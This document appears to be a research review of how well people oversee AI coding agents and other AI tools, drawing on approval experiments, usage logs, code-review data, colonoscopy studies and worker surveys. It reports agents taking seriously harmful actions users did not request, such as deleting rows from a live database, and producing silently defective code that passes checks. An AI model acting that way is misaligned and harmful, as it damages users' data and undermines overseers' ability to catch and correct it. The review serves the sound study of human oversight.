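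Testers also refused dangerous commands less often later in a session, with refusals falling from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's performance did not change. Research on prevalence and complacency would predict this decline. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people at different points, and Anthropic does not say that it assigned session length at random. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have approved everything quickly from the start, or may have had tasks that produced many routine prompts. A stronger experiment would randomly assign the dangerous command to, say, the 5th, 25th or 60th prompt and make sure that every tester reached it.

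Even if repetition caused the whole decline, it would explain only a small part of the problem, because about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. Shorter shifts could not prevent those early approvals. The more basic problem may be that a single command, shown in the middle of other work, gives people too little reason or information to stop.

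The experiment may also exaggerate how badly people review their own agents. Testers were unfamiliar with the code and had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But the experiment could also understate the problem, because people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and real dangerous commands are likely to be rarer and less obvious. With so many testers, the 13.6% has a margin of error of only about two percentage points. The larger uncertainty is whether testers behave like developers at work.

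Anthropic also published only detection rates for the experiment, without saying how many safe commands the testers refused or the check blocked, so readers can't calculate sensitivity. As a rough guide, users of the real product refuse about 3% of permission prompts. If testers refused safe commands at that rate, their d′ would be about 0.8, which is only a little better than chance and well below the 2.8 of the careful reviewer in the earlier example.

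Anthropic had an interest in the result because it used the study to justify replacing most permission prompts with its own check. It still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. That advice makes sense if the reviewer knows the system and sees such changes rarely enough to examine each one. Nothing in the experiment suggests that an ordinary prompt will produce such a review.

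### Why people were confident in faulty code

The testers made a quick decision about one command. In a second study by Dissanayake and colleagues, most participants missed the faults even though they had a full description of the task and as much time as they wanted to examine the result.

Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it was faulty and failed a set of automatic checks, with a comment that explained the problem. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers told people in advance that the checks covered only basic functions. Before handing in the code, people could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

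Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). After each task, they rated how confident they were that the code met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5.

These people did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 of the 71 tasks. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each task step by step, which let them identify where the 43 failures occurred.

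| What went wrong | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied only on the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, unrelated to any particular risk | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

General checks included running the supplied example again and asking the agent whether its code was correct. These checks give people more reasons to feel confident but don't make the defect easier to find. For example, one program was supposed to add up approved charges and subtract refunds, but the agent's version ignored refunds. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a cancelled charge would necessarily reveal this, but a test with a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

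Interviews support this explanation. One person said of the tests and checks that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct". Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to deal with unusual cases, which left the system under review to judge what might go wrong. A third noticed that the example never tested whether the program treated capital and lowercase letters alike, tested this and found the fault. In terms of action regulation theory, that person compared the result with the goal, while the others mostly compared it with what working code usually looks like.

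Some participants also deliberately checked less. One said the tasks felt low-stakes and that they would check a serious one more. Saving effort this way is sensible, but it doesn't explain why people who checked less were so sure the code met every requirement.

After the first three tasks, the researchers showed everyone which of their solutions had passed. The share of silent defects that people fixed then rose from 28% to 51%, while their average confidence on silent-defect tasks barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09. People more often tested a relevant risk and understood the result, although they did not check more often. This is encouraging evidence for feedback, but practice may explain some of the improvement, and there was no comparison group without feedback.

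A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. People fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task that had failed its checks, compared with one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is weak evidence because it comes from only six people. Employers could test the effect inexpensively by varying how long reviewers go between seeded errors.

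More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects, but experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. The study included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, but the pattern agrees with Bainbridge's view that supervisors depend on knowledge of the work they supervise. If reviewing agents replaces programming altogether, new reviewers may never acquire the skill that helped most here.

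Activity was also a poor measure of attention in this study. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, but they typed for a smaller share of the time when they caught it, possibly because they were reading or thinking. People's ratings of their own thoroughness were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Among 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the rating was 0.93 points higher on average for the task where they caught it. A reviewer's report that she was less thorough than usual may therefore be a useful warning, even though her confidence reveals little.

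The 39% detection rate is not directly comparable with the testers' 13.6%. The programmers had a clear goal and several minutes for each task, which probably helped. The faults they had to find were also far more common, with faulty code in four of the six tasks, and each person knew after the first round that the agent could not be trusted. A developer who reviews hundreds of mostly correct changes might do considerably worse. Detection also varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so different defects could have produced a very different average. Neither experiment followed anyone beyond a single session.

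## Usage records: how people review AI agents in practice

Companies that sell AI agents can see how people use them over months of real work, but their records contain a lot of data on how often users approve an agent's actions and hardly any on how often users catch its mistakes.

### Permission prompts and plans

In August 2026 Anthropic reported that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had earlier reported 93%. Users can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions a day.

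Anthropic thinks such a high rate suggests many users click through by reflex. That may be true, but the careful reviewer in the earlier example also approved 97%. If only one prompt in 1,000 proposes something dangerous, most refusals must have other causes, such as a harmless but unnecessary command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. The experiment with 1,053 testers is better evidence of inattention, because the researchers knew which command was dangerous.

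Users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, 13 times the rate for single actions. A user who rejects a plan may have caught a mistake or may prefer another approach, so the higher rate doesn't establish that people review plans much better. For example, the reviewer at the online shop could reject a refund plan because it includes customers of the wrong warehouse, or because she would rather send vouchers. Users make many of their own choices at the planning stage. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, an AI classifier attributed to users about 70% of planning decisions, but only 20% of decisions about how to carry out the plan.

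Suppose 20 of every 100 plans contain a real fault. A user who rejects 39 purely on taste will reject about eight of the faulty ones by chance. Another user might also reject 39, catching 16 faulty plans and sending back 23 sound ones because of taste.

A rejected plan at least suggests that the user read enough of it to want something different. Plans also describe the work in terms of its goal, which reviewers need in order to check it, according to action regulation theory. So people may well review plans better, but the rejection rate is weak evidence that they do. Anthropic could learn more by sorting the messages users send after rejecting a plan into preferences ("use the other library") and reports of faults ("this would delete the customer table").

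### Switching the prompts off

Many users avoid the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users have at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands (typed instructions to the computer). By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that lets the agent run some shell commands without asking. Most of these rules are very broad. For example, a rule allowing any command that starts with "python" lets the agent run any program it can write in Python.

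These choices also affect the approval rate, because the 97% covers only the prompts that people still see. If users mainly turn off prompts for routine commands, the remaining prompts should be for more doubtful ones, and a careful user would refuse more of them. But the users most inclined to approve everything may have turned prompts off entirely, in which case the figure excludes them.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve its own actions, and in 31, the user had approved a prompt that did not show what the command would do. Some reports fall into both groups. For instance, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports cannot show that skipping prompts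 is riskier than answering them, because nobody knows how many sessions of each kind passed without incident.

Anthropic tried to compare the risks of manual approval and automated checks directly, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% among sessions in which an automated check replaced most approval prompts.

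This shows that serious harm gets past manual approval in real work. It is weaker evidence about which method is safer, because users chose their own mode and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. For example, if the safety system flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 automated ones, about six manual sessions and seven automated ones would contain serious harm. Some harmful commands in the manual sessions may also have run without an approval prompt because a broad rule set by the user already allowed them.

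### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

People change how they supervise an agent as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at people who had started using Claude Code after 19 September 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. At around 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among people with about ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

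Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. In Baum and Laux's terms, the user's role changes from gate to switch.

This could be a better way to supervise agents. Approving individual commands catches few mistakes if people hardly read them, and developers can test finished code before they release it. An experienced user may also know when to look closely. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions on its public programming interface are irreversible, so people can often correct a mistake after it happens.

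But it could also be weaker supervision. Interrupting an agent can't restore a file it has already deleted, and oversight matters most for irreversible actions. About ten in eleven turns still run without interruption, and nobody knows how many of those needed one. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight.

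The two trends may also come from different sessions. If prompts were off in 40% of experienced users' turns, two very different patterns would both produce an overall interruption rate of 9%.

| | Interrupted with prompts on | Interrupted with prompts off | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users watch the agent when prompts are off | 5% | 15% | 9% |
| Nobody watches when prompts are off | 15% | 0% | 9% |

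Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would settle this, but the published curve combines them.

Anthropic used its model to classify a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 14%, users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. If experienced users interrupt for these reasons in the same proportions, they interrupt to supply context or correct the agent in only about 3% of turns.

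Experience may not be the cause of either trend. Users who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February 2026 had averaged about five a day, and they may have differed from other users from the start. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more input. It also acknowledges that the product starts everyone with prompts on, so some of the change may just be people adjusting the settings to their taste.

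### Habituation or justified trust?

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed the same reviewers over time, which avoided the problem of comparing different people. They used public records of pull requests that AI agents submitted to popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub during seven months of 2025. A pull request is a proposed code change that a reviewer can approve, send back for changes or just comment on. The analysis covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests.

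When Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews in half by date, the approval rate was 30.1% in the earlier half and 36.8% in the later half. About 52% of the reviewers approved more often in the later half, and 28% approved less often. From the first to the last of ten experience bands, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, while the rate of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. More than half of the reviews in every band contained only comments, which is why these approval rates are far below Claude Code's 97%.

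The comparison between halves is safer than the comparison across bands, because it is unclear whether each person contributes equally to every band. If the heaviest reviewers dominate the last band and were more lenient from the start, some of the 14.5-point rise reflects differences between reviewers.

To check whether reviewers had become more lenient towards everyone, Yu and colleagues then collected 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved 30.7% of agents' changes and 37.8% of people's. By June, approval of human work had fallen to 29.1%, and reviewers were approving agents' changes about ten percentage points more often. General leniency therefore does not explain the result. Approval of human work may have fallen because developers started giving easy changes to agents, so that the remaining human-written changes were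 harder to approve.

Agents' pull requests were probably not getting simpler, since their size hardly changed. But their quality may have improved, because the companies updated their agents during the year. Reviewers may also have learned which agents and tasks they could trust. Habituation, by contrast, would mean that reviewers inspect less than the remaining risk justifies. The invented figures in the table show how 100 early reviews could lead to the same later approval rate with or without habituation.

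| | Early | Later, with better code | Later, with less careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound changes, of 100 | 40 | 50 | 40 |
| Sound changes approved | 28 | 35 | 30 |
| Faulty changes approved | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| Approval rate | 30% | 37% | 37% |
| Detection rate | 97% | 96% | 88% |

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation mainly because reviewers also left fewer comments on particular lines of code. These comments fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the reviewers whose approval rates rose most reduced their comments most. Yu and colleagues argue that if trust were justified, reviewers would approve more but inspect as closely as before.

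However, comments measure the faults people find as well as the effort they make. A reviewer who reads good code carefully may have nothing to write. Suppose approvals never came with comments and all other reviews averaged 1.4 comments throughout. The rise in the approval rate from 27.9% to 42.4% would then reduce comments from 1.01 to 0.81 per review, which is almost the whole decline. The drop in comments would be stronger evidence if it also appeared among approvals alone, or among changes that later proved faulty.

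*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), which used the same collection of pull requests, found that people often comment to steer the agent, for example by telling it what to do next, rather than to review its work in the usual sense. If agents needed fewer instructions, comments would fall even if people read just as closely. The study also found that agents' pull requests frequently receive no review, and that other agents write most of the comments on those that do. Yu and colleagues' data therefore cover only people who took part in reviewing, and the larger gap in oversight may be the changes that no person examined.

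Other evidence, however, suggests that reviewers may put more effort into AI-generated code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds could reflect closer scrutiny or worse code. Yu and colleagues also found that the median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This delay runs from when the agent submits its change, so it probably reflects a longer queue more than slower reading.

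One of their tests does not rule out better agents as an explanation. In a model fitted separately to each reviewer, the number of reviews completed predicted approval better than the date did. But both increase together for any one person, and half the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, very little data for separating the two effects. If the agents were improving, each reviewer would also see better code gradually as they gained experience.

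The study shows fairly convincingly that reviewers grew more willing to approve agents' code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a measure of code quality, so the study does not show whether reviewers also let more faults through. Independent experts could test this by grading a random sample of early and late pull requests without knowing the original reviewers' decisions. If reviewers had become habituated, we would expect them to have approved a larger share of the faulty pull requests in the later period.

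### Skill after months of working with AI

The longest records of people's skill alongside AI come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, which is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Despite its name, it doesn't measure the share of adenomas found, because nobody knows how many the doctor missed. It also falls when fewer patients have any.

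Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The centres introduced AI in late 2021, and it switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% afterwards (145 of 648), a difference of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

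If 40% of patients had adenomas in both periods, the share of those patients whose adenomas the doctors found fell from 71% to 56%. But the overall detection rate would have fallen by the same amount if the doctors had stayed equally good and the share of patients with adenomas had dropped from 40% to about 32%. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and included more men, which raises it. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex and still found lower odds of detection after AI was introduced (an odds ratio of 0.69).

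The researchers could not adjust for everything that might explain the decline. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 because Poland suspended a screening programme and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. Busier doctors may look less carefully, which could explain some of the decline. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect what they find. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds seasonal variation as another possible explanation.

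Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations that used AI, which is also less than the 28.4% they had found before without help. The difference is not statistically significant after adjustment, but AI should have raised the rate. Something that affected all examinations, such as the patients or the workload, may therefore have contributed to the lower rates. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that some of AI's apparent benefit in earlier trials came from doctors doing worse on the days without it.

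Even if AI caused the fall, three months is a short time for doctors with an average of 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who rely on AI become less motivated and focused when they work without it. That would be closer to complacency than to the fading skill that Bainbridge described, and the two problems might need different remedies.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), examined what happens after doctors stop using AI. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

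| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced doctors (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group changed significantly between the first and last periods. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but they did not appear to learn anything lasting from it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect seen in the Polish doctors could be temporary, because they were still using AI on other days.

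The Norwegian trial can't exclude a loss among experienced doctors nearly as large as the Polish one. The confidence interval for their odds ratio extends down to 0.76, equivalent to a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. Inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could hide a loss of skill, and three of them performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last period.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in doctors' detection rates without AI over three years at a Japanese centre that had installed AI in half its examination rooms. The study compared 4,712 matched examinations by 53 doctors. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve without AI, while the others stayed about the same. The study was not randomised, and ordinary learning could again have offset a loss of skill.

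Performance may change over hours as well as months. *Computer-aided colonoscopy alert fatigue and its effect on adenoma detection* analysed 1,700 examinations at a Montreal hospital. With AI, doctors found adenomas in 49.9% of their first three patients of the day but only 39.9% of later ones. Without AI, the rate stayed at about 40% all day. The benefit of AI thus disappeared after the first few patients, possibly because doctors tired of its alerts. An employer who tested such a tool only in the morning would overestimate its value.

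A possible loss of skill is not in itself a reason to withdraw AI. GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports a randomised rollout across American veterans' hospitals, covering more than 334,000 colonoscopies. Detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at hospitals that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the others. The lead investigator still considers the loss of unaided skill an open question. Such a loss may matter little to patients as long as the AI is available and works well, but it matters more in an oversight role, because the reviewer is there to catch the cases the AI gets wrong.

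These doctors also kept far more practice than many reviewers of agents will. They still handled the camera and inspected the whole bowel, while the AI only marked the picture. A developer who stops writing code and only approves it gives up most of the task, so the colonoscopy studies that found no loss are weak evidence of how well that developer will review after a year.

### What logs can show about attention

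Logs are better evidence that someone did not examine an item than that they did. A developer who approves a 400-line change four seconds after opening it has not read it. Spending five minutes on the page is much weaker evidence that they have, as the experiment with circuit boards showed. Review time has to start when the item appears on the reviewer's screen, because the time since submission includes time in the queue.

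Usage records contain even less information about someone who only watches an agent, because the log can be empty whether or not that person is paying attention. The agent's maker could record whether the agent's window was open, but a person can leave it open without paying attention to it.

Employers can make logs more informative by linking each approval to what happened later, such as a reversed refund or an emergency fix to the code. This reveals some missed faults, but approvals still count as correct if nobody notices the fault. Rechecking a random sample of approvals avoids that problem but takes a lot of work when faults are rare. If experts rechecked 300 approvals and found no dangerous action, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. It makes sense to recheck a larger share of approvals for payments, deletions and other actions that could cause serious damage.

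None of the coding records described here can show how a reviewer's detection rate changes between the 50th item and the 5,000th. An employer could measure this by planting errors throughout several months of real work and pooling the results across reviewers.

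## Surveys and interviews with people who oversee AI

Usage records show that experienced users approve fewer of an agent's actions, but not whether those users are confident, tired or busy with something else, so researchers have to ask them. Respondents mostly describe having too much to check, being too little involved in the work, or being responsible for results they cannot see properly.

### Too much to check

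In March 2026 the *Harvard Business Review* published *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, a survey by Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) of 1,488 full-time US workers at large companies. They ran it for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy, with the University of California, Riverside. According to Axios' *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, the survey asked people whether they had ever had mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools "beyond one's cognitive capacity". Of those who used AI, 14% said yes. This is not the share of overseers who are worn out, because a single episode would count, as would fatigue from writing prompts all day.

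ITPro's *Concerns are mounting over the cognitive impact of AI* reports that people whose jobs involve a high degree of AI oversight described 14% more mental effort, 12% more mental fatigue and 19% more information overload than people whose jobs involve little. *'AI brain fry' is real* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives reading and interpreting text written by a language model as an example of high oversight, and having an agent complete administrative tasks as an example of low oversight.

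Search Engine Journal's *Marketers Report Highest Rates Of AI 'Brain Fry,' Report Finds* describes the high-oversight group as workers who said their AI tools required a high degree of direct monitoring. The researchers relied on these judgments about the tools and did not observe anyone doing oversight. Conscientious people may think a tool needs more monitoring than their careless colleagues think it does. The low-oversight group could also include people who are supposed to check an agent but have stopped. They would report little effort and little fatigue, so a job in which people approve work without checking it could look well designed.

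The differences may also come from the rest of the job. Suppose people in demanding jobs score 4.0 for fatigue and everyone else scores 3.0, regardless of oversight. If 60% of the high-oversight group and 20% of the low-oversight group have demanding jobs, the high-oversight group will average 3.6 and the low-oversight group 3.2, a 12.5% difference that oversight did not cause. BCG's own summary of the article says only that AI tools "may be causing" the exhaustion.

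AI also seemed to reduce burnout for some people. Those who used it to get rid of repetitive or unenjoyable tasks had burnout scores 15% lower than those who didn't, according to iHeart's *Study Warns Overusing AI Can Give Workers 'Brain Fry'* (2026). ITPro adds that their mental fatigue was not necessarily lower. Bedard and colleagues explain that burnout questionnaires mostly measure physical and emotional distress, whereas mental fatigue comes from overtaxing attention and memory. An employer who surveys reviewers only about burnout could therefore miss mental fatigue, the problem that oversight is most likely to cause.

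Removing dull work may even add to mental fatigue. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *AI promises to free workers from grunt work*, reports that psychologists argue mindless tasks give the brain time to recover. If the online shop's agent settles every easy refund and passes on only the disputed ones, the employee who investigates them has a more interesting job but no easy stretches. She may need breaks to replace the rest that easy refunds gave her.

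How employers introduced AI also seems to matter. In Help Net Security's *More AI tools, more burnout! New research explains why*, people reported less fatigue if their managers made time for questions about AI, and more if they thought the company expected extra output because of it. Rogelberg describes an eight-month study, led by Berkeley researchers, of a 200-person technology firm where AI increased employees' workload and burnout. The researchers suggest doing AI work in one block of the day. That might reduce task switching, but it would also give reviewers a long queue. Airport screeners' detection fell over a session when they handled many images per minute.

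Wang, Liu and Luo (2026), in *How does human-AI collaboration task complexity affect employee work engagement?*, tested part of the job demands-resources model on 497 full-time employees in China who worked with AI every day. In three questionnaires, sent a month apart, they asked first how complex the employees found working with AI, then how anxious they felt about learning to do it, and finally how engaged they were in their work.

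On seven-point scales, each extra point of complexity went with 0.19 points more anxiety, and each extra point of anxiety went with 0.45 points less engagement. Multiplying the two gives about 0.09 points less engagement per extra point of complexity. The overall association between complexity and engagement was not statistically significant. The researchers measured engagement only once, so the less engaged employees may have been less engaged from the start.

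Confidence made a larger difference. The study's coefficients imply that an extra point of complexity went with about 0.29 points more anxiety among people one standard deviation below average in their confidence in working with AI, but only 0.07 points more among people one standard deviation above. The model predicts this kind of buffering, but studies of control have seldom found it. Leaders who admit their limits and listen to staff also seemed to help, but not once the analysis accounted for confidence.

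However, the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues showed that confidence can be misleading in oversight. Training that makes reviewers feel capable might reduce their anxiety without helping them find more faults. Wang and colleagues measured how complex people found working with AI in general, so their results apply to reviewers only if reviewing is a large part of that work.

### Too little involvement

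Developers also describe the opposite difficulty of no longer knowing the work well enough to judge it. Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed 17 developers for about an hour each in July and August 2025. All used agents at least weekly, and 13 had programmed for seven years or more. The researchers recruited 12 of them from Microsoft, where they worked themselves, because developers elsewhere worried about confidentiality.

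Some developers spent a long time configuring an agent before a run, while others accepted the default settings. One could not choose the settings because another team had installed the agent. When planning with an agent went badly, one developer wrote the most important piece of code himself and gave it to the agent as a starting point.

During a run, participants noticed trouble mainly from indirect signs, such as a job taking too long. One participant found that correcting an agent partway through didn't work, so she stopped it, rewrote the prompt and started again. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that people watched so little because they gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. If so, watching so little would be riskier with an agent that works for hours.

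Most of the checking came after the run, and for this the developers relied on four shortcuts.

| Shortcut | What it assumes | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the work by the agent's plan | The agent did what it planned | It departs from a sound plan |
| Accept code that passes its tests | The tests cover every requirement | The fault lies in something nobody tested |
| Skim the changes and the agent's summary | Serious faults are visible at a glance | The code and summary both look plausible |
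| Trust the agent on unfamiliar subjects | The agent knows more than the reviewer | The reviewer cannot tell when it is wrong |

Dhanorkar and colleagues defend these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to agents that produce more than anyone can read. That is fair, but some of the shortcuts can be made safer. One developer argued that nobody would need to read the code if people took full responsibility for the tests. The tests would then need the careful review that the code used to get. In the coding experiment, a reviewer who relied only on the supplied checks would have caught none of the silent defects. Another developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if both agents tend to misread a request in the same way.

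Reading code may not be enough to understand it well. One developer said his understanding was "very surface level" because he hadn't written the code, and another compared it to reading somebody else's handwriting. Even changing a font size could take a while, because the person first had to work out how the program was organised. In action regulation theory, such knowledge is part of the orientation that people get from doing a task, and a reviewer has to recover it afterwards from the result.

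A reviewer can read everything and still miss mistakes. One developer had released a feature in Go, a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and "they looked legit". A log would record this as a thorough review, and he may well have been right about the code. But someone new to a language can recognise only some of its typical mistakes, so an employer should ask what a reviewer knows as well as how much she reads.

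The interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues help explain why people check less than they could. The participants were eight students and four working professionals, with an average age of 28. The researchers asked them whether they had realised at the time that they were accepting output unchecked.

People often deliberately checked less when they were in a hurry, when the task was unimportant or uninteresting, or when they trusted the AI. One said he would never use the AI's output directly for high-value work. Another knew that she was accepting things she shouldn't and called it "more of a discipline problem" than a lack of awareness. Such choices may be reasonable, and an employer can influence them by allowing more time or making clear which items are important.

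At other times people didn't notice they were working mindlessly. One said that when really busy she "might not even realize" it. Telling her to be careful would probably do little, because she already believes she is. She needs something external to interrupt her, such as a failed test or a deliberately planted error. Time pressure appeared in both kinds of account, so giving reviewers more time is a sensible place to start, whichever kind is more common.

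The participants also described signs of their lapses, including writing shorter prompts, watching videos while the agent worked and slouching. None of these signs was reliable. For example, someone might write a short prompt out of laziness or to be efficient. In the later experiment, the researchers recorded people's eye movements and heart rates, but neither reliably distinguished the tasks where people fixed a silent defect from those where they didn't. For now, employers can't rely on a sensor instead of asking people about their attention.

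### Responsibility without a clear view

*When AI works, employees worry* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) studied how handing tasks to an agent while still having to answer for the results affects people after working hours. It surveyed 642 hybrid or mostly remote employees who used AI for work at least once a week. They first rated how readily available AI was to them and how much they depended on it to carry out tasks. Seven weeks later, they answered questions about vigilance, rumination, detachment from work and recovery.

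"Vigilance" here means continuing concern, outside working hours, about work that an AI has taken over, which differs from its meaning in Mackworth's experiments. Twelve questions covered the work's progress and quality, possible errors, and the feeling of having lost control. A high score shows that someone worries about mistakes, but it doesn't show whether they find them.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a chain from the availability of AI to poor recovery. The coefficients are in standard deviations.

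| Link in the chain | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| More available AI, more dependence on it | 0.49 |
| More dependence, more vigilance | 0.43 |
| More vigilance, more rumination about work | 0.41 |
| More rumination, less detachment from work | −0.39 |
| More detachment, better recovery | 0.40 |

Each link is moderate, but the effect of the whole chain is their product, −0.013. Someone whose access to AI was one standard deviation above average would recover worse by about a hundredth of a standard deviation through this route, which is negligible. Vigilance has a much stronger association with recovery, about −0.33 when all the paths leading from it in the model are added up. If the associations are causal, an employer would achieve more by reducing the worry than by restricting access to the tools in the evening.

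Zhang and colleagues measured everything from vigilance to recovery in the same questionnaire, so their data cannot show that these links are causal. People who were already tired and slept badly may have worried more about their work. A model in which poor recovery came first fitted the data less well, but comparing models cannot establish which came first when the survey measured both at once. The questionnaire model also fitted almost perfectly, which is unusual for real answers and a good reason to repeat the study.

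Zhang and colleagues think people worry because they remain accountable for work they no longer control. They note in support that worry was linked to rumination about as strongly among people who liked to keep work and home separate as among others. But they did not measure accountability, and people might instead worry because their AI makes a lot of mistakes. An employer could test the explanation with a handover like the one between hospital shifts. Half of the staff with agents running overnight would formally pass responsibility to a colleague on duty, and the other half would keep it. If accountability causes the worry, the first group should worry less, even though the agents are equally reliable.

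The interviews suggest that people may have to deal with an AI system's faults without having the control or knowledge to prevent them. Sterz and colleagues call these causal power and epistemic access. "Unclear responsibility" therefore does not quite describe the problem. The developer whose agent another team had installed still had to deal with what it produced. In the coding experiment, one person understood what the program was supposed to output but not all of the code, and accepted it after running the tests. In both cases, it was fairly clear who would have to deal with a fault.

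In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make this complaint about AI agents in general. They argue that the burden of oversight falls almost entirely on users, whom companies tell to "review" and "double-check" without giving them the means to do it well. The paper is a position paper, and Passi also worked on the interviews with the 17 developers, so the two are not independent evidence. Still, a job description that only says who is responsible for an agent's mistakes would not fix this, because it would also have to say what that person can see, change and stop.

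### What people cannot report about their own reviewing

One of the more worrying results of the BCG survey is that people who reported brain fry also reported making more mistakes, both minor and serious. They may have made more, but while reviewers can report how tired they feel, they can only report the missed faults they later learn about. If one reviewer misses ten faults and learns of one, while another misses four and learns of three, the better reviewer will report three times as many mistakes. Comparing self-reported errors between jobs could therefore make a job with good feedback look worse than a job with none.

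Most surveys of a job also miss the people who have left it. In the BCG survey, 34% of workers with brain fry intended to quit, compared with 25% of the others. If the most exhausted reviewers leave, a survey of those who remain will understate how exhausting the job is. Studies with several questionnaires can lose people in a similar way. Wang and colleagues started with 710 participants and analysed data from 497, and the most overworked may have been the least inclined to keep answering.

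Interviews are good at revealing practices that nobody had thought to ask about, such as running the same prompt on two agents, but interviews with 17 people cannot show how common a practice is. Even if 16% of all developers did something, a random sample of 17 would have about a one-in-twenty chance of including none of them. These 17 were also experienced users at mostly well-funded companies. Dhanorkar and colleagues expect other people to find oversight harder, which is plausible but untested.

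Self-reports are more useful when researchers compare the same person's answers with each other, as they did with the thoroughness ratings in the coding experiment. A shop could ask its refund clerk a single question at the end of each shift, how carefully she had been able to check that day, and look for changes over several months. If the shop also used seeded errors, it could see whether she misses more of them on days when she reports checking less carefully.

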